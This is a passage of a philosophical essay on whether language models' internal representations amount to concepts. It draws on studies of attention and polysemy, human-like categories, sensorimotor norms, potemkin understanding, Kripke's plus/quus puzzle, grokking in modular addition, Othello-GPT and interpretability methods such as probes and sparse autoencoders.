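| The river burst its bank | (0.5, 1.5) | 0.32 | 0.95 |

The two occurrences of "bank" began with the same vector, and their similarity to each other is now only 0.6.

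This simple version fails on "She crossed the river to ask for a loan at the bank". All three words get the same weight, so "bank" stays at (1, 1). Real models avoid this by multiplying each vector by three sets of learned numbers to produce a query, a key and a value, rather than comparing the vectors directly. The match between one word's query and another word's key determines the weight, and the model then uses the weights to mix the values. Training can therefore make some relations count for more than others. If "bank" had already taken up information from "ask for", a later layer might give "loan" a weight of 0.6, "bank" 0.3 and "river" 0.1. With the values left as they are, the result is (1.5, 0.5), the same place "bank" ended up in the first sentence.

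A model repeats this many times. The smaller version of BERT has 12 layers with 12 sets of learned numbers in each, and GPT-3 has 96 layers with 96 sets in each. Nobody specifies which relation any set should track.

### Words without a list of senses

Grindrod uses this mechanism to address an old dispute about polysemy, where one word has several related senses. For example, "book" means a physical object when a book falls on someone's toe, but it means the contents when a book breaks her heart. One theory is that speakers store a list of senses. Critics object that this treats "book" like "bank", whose senses are unrelated, and that speakers keep producing new senses that no list contains. Another theory is that each word has a single core meaning, which context modifies. A third is that meanings lie in a continuous space, where a word with related senses occupies a region and every point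 in the region is a possible sense.

Grindrod argues that the transformer, the type of network behind current language models, combines the core meaning with the continuous space. A word's fixed vector acts as the core, and attention can move it to any of an indefinite number of positions. Even a word with unrelated senses starts from a single fixed vector. The neighbours of "rock" in BERT include "stone" and "boulder" but also "pop" and "punk", so its vector reflects both the geological and the musical sense. Attention then uses context to separate the senses. Grindrod cites a study in which BERT's vectors for different senses of a word tended to lie further apart when people judged the senses to be less related.

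Grindrod also places transformers in a dispute about how far meaning depends on context. Suppose somebody has painted a plant's brown leaves green. "The leaves are green" may be true if a stage designer says it and false if a botanist does. Contextualists think that every sentence varies in this way. Their opponents, the minimalists, hold that a sentence also has a literal meaning that stays the same. In a transformer, each word has a standing vector, as a minimalist would expect, but attention almost always changes it. Grindrod concludes that transformers fall between the two camps, in a position that philosophers had neglected.

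A change in a vector may not be a change in meaning. Grindrod points out that the vectors for "Birds fly" differ if the sentence follows "London is the capital of England", though birds and flying are the same in both cases. His argument also assumes that language models interpret sentences and that the vectors carry the interpretation. He acknowledges this, and suggests that sceptics can treat a transformer as a scientific model of an interpreter. So the argument can't establish that the vectors have content, but it does explain how a finite system can respond to "book" or "vehicle" in unlimited ways without storing a definition or a list of senses.

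### Categories and their typical members

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) examine whether training on word use produces groups that resemble human categories. They digitised results from classic experiments by Rosch and by McCloskey and Glucksberg, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories. They then took vectors for these items from more than 40 models with up to 72 billion weights.

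Shani and colleagues used k-means to find a model's own categories. The algorithm places centres among the vectors, assigns each item to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its items, and repeats until the groups stop changing. It is not given the names of the human categories. They scored the agreement between the two groupings on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect match. The fixed vectors averaged about 0.45, and the best layers reached about 0.55. A version of BERT with 340 million weights scored 0.60, as well as or better than models a hundred times its size. Word2vec also did about as well as recent language models.

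They also followed one model, OLMo-7B, through 57 saved stages of its training. Its agreement with human categories rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 steps and only slowly after that, so the broad categories form early.

The models did much worse on typicality. People rate a robin as a better example of a bird than a penguin, so Shani and colleagues checked whether the vector for "robin" was also closer to the vector for "bird". They measured how well the rankings matched with a correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. With fixed vectors, BERT reached 0.38, but most models that predict the next token stayed below 0.15. The layers that separated the categories best were even worse at ranking the members within them.

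This evidence concerns distances between vectors, and it may underestimate what the models can do. In a large model, dozens of layers transform a word's fixed vector, and that vector's distance from "bird" also reflects how often the words occur and in what grammatical positions. Shani and colleagues didn't ask the models which birds are typical, and they couldn't test models such as GPT-5 or Claude, whose vectors are not public.

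Their most striking claim is that models compress meaning more than people do. They score a set of categories by adding two costs, and a lower total is better:

cost = complexity + β × distortion

Complexity is how much information, in bits, an item's category gives about which item it is. For eight items, it is 0 bits if they all share one category, 1 bit if they form two categories of four, because the category rules out half of the items, and 3 bits if each item has its own category. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its category. Larger categories reduce complexity but usually increase distortion. Shani and colleagues added the two measures with equal weight (β = 1) and found that the models' own groups always had a lower total than the human categories. They conclude that models are biased towards statistical efficiency, whereas human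 categories keep details that people need for flexible reasoning.

But k-means reduces the distances between items and their centres, so it directly lowers one of the two penalties. The people whose categories it was compared with had sorted birds and furniture without using these vectors. Some of the difference therefore comes from the method, and the result is weak evidence that human and model concepts serve different purposes. The penalty also had no clear connection with how well the models did on a standard test of knowledge.

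### Choosing the odd one out

Another way to compare concepts is to look at choices. In the odd-one-out task, a participant sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) explains that the third object affects which similarities matter. Tomato and milk go together if the third object is a table, since both are food. If the third object is wine, milk may go with the wine, since both are drinks, leaving the tomato as the odd one out.

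*Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025) reports that the human data for this task contain 4.7 million judgements by 12,340 people about 1,854 objects. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) also collected 4.7 million judgements about 1,854 objects from language models, including multimodal ones, which process pictures as well as text. Since 1,854 objects form over a billion possible triples, each set of judgements covers less than half of one per cent of them.

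Du and colleagues then looked for a small set of numbers for each object that would reproduce the choices. In our example, we can score each object by hand for food, drink and furniture, so that tomato is (2, 0, 0), milk (2, 2, 0), wine (1, 3, 0) and table (0, 0, 3). Multiplying and adding as before gives tomato and milk a similarity of 4, and each has a similarity of 0 with the table, so the table is the odd one out. If wine replaces the table, the tomato becomes the odd one out, because milk and wine have a similarity of 8, compared with 4 for tomato and milk and 2 for tomato and wine.

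For the real judgements, Du and colleagues represented each object with 66 numbers, one per dimension. The objects fell into groups much like those people form, and the researchers could interpret the individual dimensions. The numbers also matched patterns of activity in human brain regions that respond to bodies, scenes and faces. They conclude that the models' representations share basic features with human ones but are "not identical" to them.

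Researchers fitted the 66 dimensions afterwards to summarize the models' choices, and a model need not store anything like them. Still, the agreement is hard to explain if each concept is a stored definition. We could use a definition of "milk" to decide whether something is milk, but not whether milk is more like a tomato or more like wine, which depends on what else is being compared.

### Words for things that people smell, hold and kick

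Similarity judgements about objects leave out a large part of human experience, such as how a flower smells. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and language models rated about 4,442 words on 18 scales. Seven scales had no direct connection with the senses, such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine something is. Six measured how much people experience it through a particular sense, and five measured how much they experience it by moving a particular part of the body. The human ratings came from two earlier surveys, with 829 and 3,500 participants. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini each rated the words four times, following nearly the same instructions as the human participants.

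People disagree about such things too, so Xu and colleagues used the agreement between pairs of people as a baseline. They counted the scales on which they found no evidence that a model agreed with people less than people agreed with each other.

| Type of scale | GPT-4 | All four models together |
|---|---|---|
| Not about the senses or movement | 7 of 7 | 16 of 28 |
| Senses | 4 of 6 | 4 of 24 |
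| Movement | 2 of 5 | 2 of 20 |

The last two rows show that GPT-3.5, PaLM and Gemini never reached the human level on the senses or on movement. When Xu and colleagues also applied representational similarity analysis to the ratings, the two OpenAI models fell only slightly short on the senses but far short on movement, while the Google models fell short on both.

Xu and colleagues suspect that people seldom describe movements in writing. They also think that training on images helped. GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, whereas GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained only on text. The more a scale had to do with vision, the more GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5, and this relationship accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement, compared with about 26% for Gemini and PaLM. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a controlled experiment, since the newer models differ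 from the older ones in more than their training on images.

GPT-4's results also count against the view that these ratings require a body. On touch, and on actions with the hand and arm, it agreed with individual people better than they agreed with each other. This may be because a model's ratings resemble an average over many writers, and an average tends to be closer to any one person than another individual is. People born with little or no sight judge colours much as sighted people do, which is further evidence against the need for bodily experience. A commentary on the study, *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* (Ciaccio and Rinaldi, 2025), treats language models as a tool for separating what language contributes to human concepts from what the senses contribute.

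More training on ratings can narrow the gap. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a study in which researchers trained models on part of the human sensory ratings and their performance on such ratings improved substantially. Either the models had most of the information already and needed to learn how people use the scale, or they picked up new regularities from the examples. In neither case did they smell anything. (Whether a word can refer to flowers without any contact with flowers is a separate question.)

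### What comes to mind unprompted

In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested what models produce without a rating scale to tell them what to consider. They gave 21 models 293 abstract nouns and asked for four properties or associations for each. For "art", a person may think of a painting, a feeling of awe, a concert, or creativity. The researchers sorted the answers into four groups: the senses and movement, emotions and inner states, social life, and mere word associations. For each noun, they compared the proportion of answers in each group with the proportion in human answers.

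The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all far more capable than the ones Xu and colleagues tested. The newer models still gave more word associations than people did, and fewer emotions and inner states. The best correlation between a model and people was 0.37, while the expected correlation between two groups of people was about 0.97. Larger models did not reliably do better, and the models resembled each other much more than they resembled people.

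Some features of the experiment might exaggerate the gap. The nouns came from a German study, but the models worked with English translations, and another language model sorted their answers. However, the correlations hardly changed when the researchers sorted the answers of three leading models by hand. A second experiment, with 236 abstract words and different categories, gave a similar result, 0.33 against 0.91.

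Chlapanis and colleagues then had the same models rate 751 nouns on 14 scales, such as how strongly a word relates to emotion or to taste. This time the best model reached 0.76, against an estimated human limit of 0.89, and larger models did better. So models can rate how strongly "justice" relates to emotion when asked, but they mention emotion much less often when they describe justice freely. We can't tell from one test what a model's concept contains, because the answer depends on how the researcher asks.

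### Defining a concept and applying it

Hampton's participants could use everyday words they couldn't define. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) looked for the opposite failure, in which a model defines a concept correctly and then misapplies it. In their main example, GPT-4o explains that an ABAB rhyme scheme rhymes alternate lines. It then completes a poem with a word that doesn't rhyme and, when asked, recognises that it doesn't.

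Mancoridis and colleagues argue that a few exam questions can show whether a student understands haiku, because people misunderstand it in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the middle line has eight syllables will make that mistake both when defining haiku and when writing one. The researchers call a set of questions a keystone if nobody with any human misunderstanding could answer all of them correctly. For people, asking for a definition is often a keystone. If a model can answer the keystone questions correctly and still have the concept wrong, then exams written for people don't show what the model understands. The researchers call such cases potemkins, after the sham villages that Potemkin supposedly built.

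They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, strict dominance and the sunk cost fallacy. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, it then had to judge whether examples fit the concept, produce its own example, and edit an example so that it would or wouldn't fit.

The potemkin rate is the share of these later answers that are wrong, doubled for the task of judging whether an example is genuine. A model that guesses on that task will be wrong half the time, so the doubling gives it a rate of 1. If a model defines slant rhyme correctly and then misjudges three examples out of ten, its rate is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. The overall rate for judging examples was 0.55, so about 27.5% of the judgements were wrong. The rate for producing and editing examples was lower, at 0.40, but it was not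 doubled, so the models were wrong more often on those tasks, in 40% of their answers.

We would need to know how people do on the same tasks before accepting that no human could give such answers, and Mancoridis and colleagues didn't measure this. They say the tasks were not too hard for people and support this with examples of errors that someone who understood the concept wouldn't make. But this is less clear for some of the questions. In psychology, for instance, experts decided whether 40 posts from an online forum about overreacting showed particular biases.

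Millière and Buckner apply the distinction between competence and performance to language models. A system may fail a task for reasons other than lacking the ability the task is meant to test. Rhyme, for example, depends on sound, which a text model learns about only indirectly. A student who has learned English entirely from books might define rhyme perfectly and still expect "cough" to rhyme with "through". She understands what a rhyme is but doesn't know how the words sound. So a correct definition isn't always a keystone, even for people. But not knowing how words sound can't explain the errors in game theory, which doesn't involve sound.

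To address the possible objection that one definition is too easy a test for anyone, Mancoridis and colleagues also required models to classify several examples correctly before counting them as having passed. The models that met this stricter standard did only modestly better on further examples.

To find out whether the models had a consistent but wrong concept or no stable concept at all, the researchers had each model produce an example or a non-example and later asked it, in a separate conversation, which of the two it was. The score was again twice the rate of disagreement. It averaged 0.22 but varied widely between models. GPT-4o scored 0.64, so it contradicted itself in about a third of cases. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 0.04, yet its potemkin rates were about as high as those of the others, so it apparently often misapplied concepts consistently.

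In a further test, models wrote new questions about a concept, answered them, and then graded the answers. One model correctly concluded that two people are third cousins if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers, but then marked this answer wrong. The average rate of disagreement was 0.62 after doubling. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound, since a model may also approve its own mistakes. That holds only if each disagreement reveals a misunderstanding of the concept, but a slip in counting generations would also produce a disagreement.

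The newest models in these tests date from early 2025, so we can't infer from the rates how often current models fail this way. *The Grounding Gap* offers some indirect evidence from 2026. It doesn't test definitions, but it shows that recent models still use information less readily in free answers than when asked for it directly.

### What the statistics of use already explain

Unlike the ferry company's program, which applies one definition of a vehicle in every case, the trained models in these experiments shift a word's vector from sentence to sentence, and their similarity judgements depend on what else is being compared. When they state a definition, it doesn't control how they classify examples. The potemkin results are strong evidence for this, even though Mancoridis and colleagues present them as a failure of the models. The park program could not have a correct definition and still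 give wrong verdicts on clear cases, because it derives its verdicts from the definition.

The results don't support the conclusion that the meaning of "vehicle" in such a model goes beyond anything finite the model has learned. Word2vec has no attention and does little more than record which words occur near each other, yet it sorts birds, fruit and furniture about as well as models many thousands of times more complex. Words used in similar ways get similar vectors, and we should expect distances between vectors to produce graded judgements. The agreement with people may have the same source, since people wrote the sentences.

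The results also don't show that the models' concepts are nothing more than statistics. The argument that training on patterns of use can only produce a summary of those patterns commits what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. A child also learns "game" from a finite number of uses. To settle the question, we would need to test cases that past uses alone don't clearly decide, but most of the items in these experiments are familiar things such as robins, chairs and tomatoes.

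## Whether past occurrences settle new cases

Each of us has worked out only a finite number of sums, yet we take "plus" to give one correct answer for all the others, including sums nobody has come across before. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke asked what makes this true.

### Plus and quus

Imagine a schoolgirl who has never added a number as large as 57. She now works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have answered 5, because what she has always meant by "plus" is a different function, called quus:

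x quus y = x + y if x and y are both below 57, and 5 otherwise

Every sum the girl has done fits quus as well as addition. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, stress that the sceptic accepts arithmetic, including that 68 and 57 add up to 125. He asks which fact about her makes her word "plus" stand for addition. His question also differs from the old worry that the future may not resemble the past. Kripke supposes that we know everything about her past, including what went through her mind, and still doubts that we would find such a fact.

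She might reply that she learned a procedure, which is to count out two heaps of marbles, push them together and count the result. But she has counted only a finite number of heaps, so perhaps by "count" she meant "count in the usual way unless one of the heaps had 57 or more marbles, in which case say 5". If she explains "count" with another rule, the sceptic can reinterpret that one too. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) quotes Wittgenstein's earlier, more general statement of the paradox: "every course of action can be made to accord with the rule."

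Kripke's sceptical argument also applies outside mathematics. Our past uses of "vehicle" also fit a word that applies to vehicles everywhere except on Neptune, where it applies to teapots. Kripke's sceptic questions ordinary cases, starting with mathematical ones, whereas open texture concerns strange cases that may have no answer, and Waismann thought mathematics was free of it.

### Dispositions, communities and natural rules

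The obvious answer is that the girl was disposed to say 125 before anyone asked her, just as a dry sugar lump is soluble. Kripke objected that dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to give their sum. Her dispositions also include her mistakes. If she tends to forget to carry when she is tired, she is disposed to answer 115 at those times. If "plus" meant whatever function matched the answers she was disposed to give, 115 would be correct and she could never make a mistake in addition. A disposition is also a fact about what she will say, whereas meaning addition seems to imply something about what she ought to say.

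We could appeal instead to what she would answer with unlimited time and memory and no lapses. Kripke replied that nobody knows what a person with such a brain would say. If we stipulate that she would answer in line with what she means, we have assumed what we wanted to explain. Jerry Fodor answered that physicists use laws about ideal gases without knowing everything else that would be true if such gases existed. His reply is fair for very long numbers but works less well for mistakes, because we have to know which function she means before we can say which of her habits are lapses.

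Kripke's own solution relies on the community. Other people say that the girl means addition as long as her answers agree with theirs, and they correct her when she says 115. This makes it possible for her to be wrong. But the community has also done only a finite number of sums, and it is hard to see what it would mean for the whole community to be wrong. Barman and colleagues add that correction shows which answers count as correct, but not what ability produces them. They also say that language models are in a different position, because at test time their answers are compared only with a benchmark, a fixed record of people's past judgements.

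A more promising reply uses David Lewis's idea that some properties are more natural than others. Quus needs a special clause that addition doesn't, so addition is the better candidate for what "plus" means when the girl's use fits both. Kripke rejected appeals to simplicity, arguing that it helps us choose between hypotheses about a fact, while the sceptic denies that there is any fact. Lewis can accept that point because he takes naturalness to be part of what makes it true that she means addition, not merely a guide to what she means. This reply won't persuade those who doubt that some functions are more natural than others.

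### A network that adds on a circle

We can read every weight in a trained network, while we have no such access to the procedure the girl uses. Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113 in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). Addition modulo 113 works like a clock with 113 hours. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which is one full turn and 13 more, so the answer is 13. The numbers run from 0 to 112, which gives 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs. The researchers trained the network on 30% of these, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest.

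It soon answered every training pair correctly, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low. At that stage it resembled someone who computes quus, since its answers matched addition on the old cases and mostly differed from it on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this kind of delayed jump grokking.

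Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the finished network adds. It first converts each number into an angle. At frequency *k*, the number *a* becomes a turn of *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113, and the network represents this angle by its sine and cosine. It then combines the two turns with a formula from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

A matching formula gives the sine. Full turns drop out automatically, because a hand that has gone once round the circle is back where it started. The network then scores every possible answer *c* by turning back through *c*:

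score = cos(w(a + b − c))

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the correct answer, but with a single frequency, a wrong answer can score almost as high. With *k* = 1, the correct answer to 55 + 71, which is 13, scores 1, and 14 scores 0.998. The network mainly used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up their scores. With equal weights, 13 gets a total of 5 and 14 gets about −2.

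Several interventions supported this account. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the predictions clearly worse, but removing everything else improved them. When the researchers replaced 433 of the 512 units in one layer with simple trigonometric formulas, the accuracy stayed the same.

The network learned this method from the training examples combined with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Without that penalty or something similar, it kept memorising and never generalised. With weight decay, the trigonometric method began to form after about 1,400 passes, long before the results on unseen pairs improved, and the penalty later removed the memorised answers. A bias towards simpler solutions was therefore physically part of how this network formed, regardless of what the researchers thought about simplicity.

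### Which rivals the experiment excludes

Suppose a rule gives the correct sum for this network's 3,830 training pairs and 5 for every other pair. The training data fit this rule perfectly, but they also fit a vast number of others, since each of the remaining 8,939 pairs could have any of 113 answers. The researchers could check every pair, so the test results alone are enough to show that the trained network follows none of the rules that differ widely from addition on those remaining pairs. Inspecting the network shows that its answers for these pairs come from the same calculation as its answers for the training pairs, which explains why they agree with addition.

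Other rival rules still fit the network because it has no input for 113 or any larger number. It reads the starting angles of its inputs from a table with 113 entries, and a 114th entry could contain anything. So nothing about the network supports addition modulo 113 over a rule that agrees with it for inputs up to 112 and gives 5 for larger ones.

The network also receives its inputs as arbitrary labels, so we can reinterpret them much as we reinterpreted the names in the yard. If each label stands for three times its usual number, modulo 113, then "55" stands for 52, "71" for 100 and "13" for 39, and 52 + 100 is 39 modulo 113. Multiplying by any number from 1 to 112 preserves every sum in the same way. The trigonometric method works equally well under all 112 interpretations, so it doesn't determine which one is right.

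A network can do modular addition in more than one way. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports earlier findings that changes in the training settings can lead to qualitatively different mechanisms. However, *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in a very different network, an image generator that had learned modular addition from pictures.

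### Addition without a largest number

Ordinary addition has no upper limit, so nobody can check every pair of numbers. Barman and colleagues trained language models on sums of numbers up to a certain length and then tested them on longer ones. They also gave one model labels marking each digit's column, which help it line up units with units but don't specify how to carry.

| Model | Longest numbers in training | Correct up to that length | 1 or 2 digits longer | 3 or 4 digits longer |
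|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 99% | 14% | 2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B with column labels | 20 digits | 92% | 73% | 34% |

Barman and colleagues say that the plus/quus problem predicts such a collapse. This seems wrong, because Kripke's argument makes no prediction about errors and applies just as well to someone who never gets a sum wrong. The collapse better supports the narrower conclusion that these models had not learned a procedure that extends to longer numbers. Even for that, the evidence is not conclusive, since most people would also fail at 20-digit sums without pen and paper. Barman and colleagues answer that someone who has mastered the rule should get gradually worse, not fail suddenly at the edge of the training range.

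In another test, they gave models an explicit digit-by-digit rule for addition and asked them to write down every step. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but its steps followed the rule correctly in only 24 of those 90. At 35 digits, it got 39 sums right. These models are small by 2026 standards and worked without tools such as a calculator, so we can infer little from these results about the best current systems. But the results do show that a correct answer is poor evidence about which rule a model used to reach it.

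Larger models can also mix several methods. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes how Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates that the sum is around 92, while others work out that it ends in 5 and that its last two digits are 95. Together they produce the right answer. It isn't obvious that any one pathway is the model's rule for "plus", or what the rule would be if the pathways disagreed on a sum.

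### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves such as "E3, D3, C5". They gave it no board or rules, but it learned to predict legal moves almost every time.

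Li used a story, which Beckmann and Queloz retell, to explain what they looked for next. A crow sits outside the window where two friends play Othello, and after many games it begins to call out legal moves. On its perch, the friends find seeds arranged in a grid that matches the current position. They rearrange the seeds, and the crow calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement.

The researchers found the network's representation of the board with probes, which read the state of each square from the network's activations. Linear probes, the simplest kind, at first failed to find "black" and "white". Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg then looked for "mine" and "yours", as seen by the player about to move, and their linear probes read all 64 squares with near-perfect accuracy. When they edited the activations to change a square from "mine" to "empty", the network's predicted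 moves changed to fit the altered board.

This helps explain how Othello-GPT can handle games it has never processed. The network converts even a new list of moves into a board position and predicts from that. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider such models the most plausible case of a network gaining states about something beyond its text through prediction alone, because tracking the board helps it predict the next move.

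The mechanism behind the board seems less tidy than the one for modular addition. Beckmann and Queloz cite preliminary evidence of many local rules, such as one that applies only if a player has just moved to A4 and the neighbouring squares are in a particular state. Other parts of the network track how far the game has progressed and favour the edge squares late in the game. This mechanism could work in almost every position and still fail in a rare one that its local rules don't cover.

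### A city map and a law of gravity

A program's rate of legal moves can be a weak test of what it has learned about a game. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that ignores the board and picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

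The researchers proposed stricter tests, based on a theorem about formal languages. If two routes through a city end at the same junction, exactly the same onward routes are possible from both. If they end at different junctions, at least one onward route is possible from one junction but not the other. A model has an accurate map only if it treats the first pair of routes alike and distinguishes the second pair. Because the difference between two junctions may only show several turns later, the researchers compared whole continuations and not just the next turn.

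Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on directions for taxi rides through Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections in their data. The models chose a valid next turn nearly 100% of the time and usually found the shortest route. Their activations also seemed to encode the taxi's current location. But the models did badly on stricter tests. When the researchers reconstructed the map implied by the models' routes, it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. The models also failed when the researchers added detours, which a driver with an accurate map could have handled.

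Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested what a network carries over to a new task. They invented many tasks whose answers depended only on the true state, such as the position on an Othello board, and trained the network briefly on a few examples of each. If the network relies on the position, two lists of moves that lead to the same board should get the same answer, and lists that lead to different boards should often get different answers. On scales where 1 is perfect, a transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating the same boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer without the earlier Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84.

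These results are compatible with the probe results, because a network can track the board and use it to predict moves without using it for anything else. When Vafa and colleagues trained networks to output the whole board, their outputs often contained errors that left the set of legal moves unchanged.

Their main example came from astronomy. Kepler described the orbits of the planets as ellipses, and Newton later explained them with a law on which the force between two bodies depends on their masses and the distance between them:

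F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

The researchers trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, and it predicted new orbits almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict forces, and used a program to search for the formula that best matched its predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, all wrong. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

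This shows that the network had not learned Newton's law, but it might have learned another general law. Kepler, for example, predicted orbits without calculating forces. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, examined the same network and found a more basic problem. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, so the network had to learn which positions were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it could hardly calculate forces.

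Liu and colleagues therefore gave their own transformers continuous coordinates, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. These transformers fitted ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had. When the researchers also restricted the network to the most recent positions, they report, it came to represent Newtonian forces. The same kind of planetary data led to different general laws depending on how many past positions the network could use. The two laws agree on undisturbed orbits, but if a passing star pulled a planet off its ellipse, only a model that calculates forces could predict its path. The network's design therefore helped to settle a case that the training examples left open.

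### What a mechanism settles

Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three levels of understanding in language models. Conceptual understanding means connecting the many ways a thing can appear, such as different descriptions of one bridge. Understanding the state of the world means representing how things currently stand, as Othello-GPT does with its board. Principled understanding means replacing separate facts with one mechanism that generates them, and their main example is modular addition. They consider all three functional analogues of human understanding, and they warn that language models often rely on many crude mechanisms at once.

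We can use these levels without accepting that the networks understand anything. Principled understanding matters most for whether content exceeds occurrences, because a general mechanism gives a result for inputs that nobody has tried. In the modular addition network, the weights determine the output for the 8,939 pairs it never trained on. This is more than we could learn from a record of its training, and more than we know about the girl. For Othello-GPT and the taxi models, the evidence supports the weaker claim that they extend to many new cases, but perhaps not by a single rule.

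However, settling what a network will output does not settle what it should output. Kripke raised this point about calculating machines. A machine can jam or wear out, and we can call this a breakdown only if we already know which function the machine is supposed to compute. He thought that function depended on the designer's intentions.

Suppose the finished network answered 81 to 40 + 40. We could say that it adds and has made a mistake, or that it perfectly computes a function that differs from addition in this one case. A researcher might find that the trigonometric part gives 80 and that leftover memorised weights change it to 81. That would be a good reason, which Kripke did not have in the girl's case, to describe the network as an adder with a flaw. When Nanda and colleagues removed such leftovers, the network's predictions improved. But they measured the improvement against the true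 sums, so the result can't show that the true sums were the network's own standard.

Inspecting a network helps even less when it departs from addition systematically. Imagine two laboratories with identical networks that add numbers below 57 and otherwise output 5. One laboratory wanted a network that computes quus. The other wanted addition, but its training data contained only small numbers. Researchers would find the same switch at 57 in both networks, and both would output 5 for 68 + 57. The first laboratory wanted that output, but the second would count it as a mistake. If either network has a standard of its own, that standard must come from something besides the network's present mechanism, perhaps from the history of what its training selected.

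## What interpretability methods capture of a concept

Nanda and colleagues could check their account of the modular addition network against every possible input. Nobody can check an account of "vehicle" in a language model this way, because there is no complete list of inputs and people disagree about the right answer for some of them. Interpretability researchers instead look for an internal state associated with vehicles, name it, and test how well the name fits. When the name fits badly, the state may have content that the name misses, or the researchers may have named something that isn't a unit in the network.

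### Probes and concept vectors

Researchers found the board inside Othello-GPT with probes, small classifiers that read a chosen property from a network's activations. To make one for "vehicle", they collect sentences that mention vehicles and sentences that don't, and record the network's activation vector *h* for each. They then look for a direction *w* and a number *b* such that

w · h + b

is positive for the first group and negative for the second. If this also works on new sentences, the activations carry information about vehicles. But the network may not use that information. The activations of the models trained on taxi routes seemed to encode the taxi's location, for example, although the map implied by their routes contained impossible streets.

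Concept activation vectors also test whether a network uses a concept. Researchers supply examples of the concept and find a direction in the network's activations that separates them from other examples. Then they measure how much the network's output would change if an activation moved slightly in that direction. If a small step towards "striped" raises an image classifier's score for "zebra", the classifier is sensitive to stripes, or at least to whatever the researchers' striped examples had in common.

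In both methods, people choose the concept before they look inside the network. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, find the same is true of many other techniques. Network Dissection, a method for image networks, compares each unit with a fixed list of objects, materials and colours. Researchers who build "persona vectors" begin by describing a personality trait in words. Such methods can show that a network has something like one of our concepts, but they are poor at finding the boundaries of the network's version. If a network groups vehicles with lifts and stretchers, for example, a probe trained on sentences about lorries and sonnets will separate the two without showing that the group also includes lifts.

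### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder without choosing a concept first. It is a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list, called a dictionary. Researchers treat each direction as a feature, a single unit of representation. The dictionary usually has more features than the vector has entries because of superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions. If so, the features' directions overlap, and a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things.

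Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the standard formulas. The autoencoder converts an activation vector *x* into a list of feature strengths *f*, and then converts the strengths into a reconstruction x̂:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The matrices W and the vectors b contain numbers that the autoencoder learns. The function σ rules out negative strengths and helps to keep most of them at zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training minimises a loss with two main parts:

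loss = |x − x̂|² + λ S(f)

The first part penalises inaccurate reconstructions, the second penalises the use of many features, and λ sets how much the second part counts.

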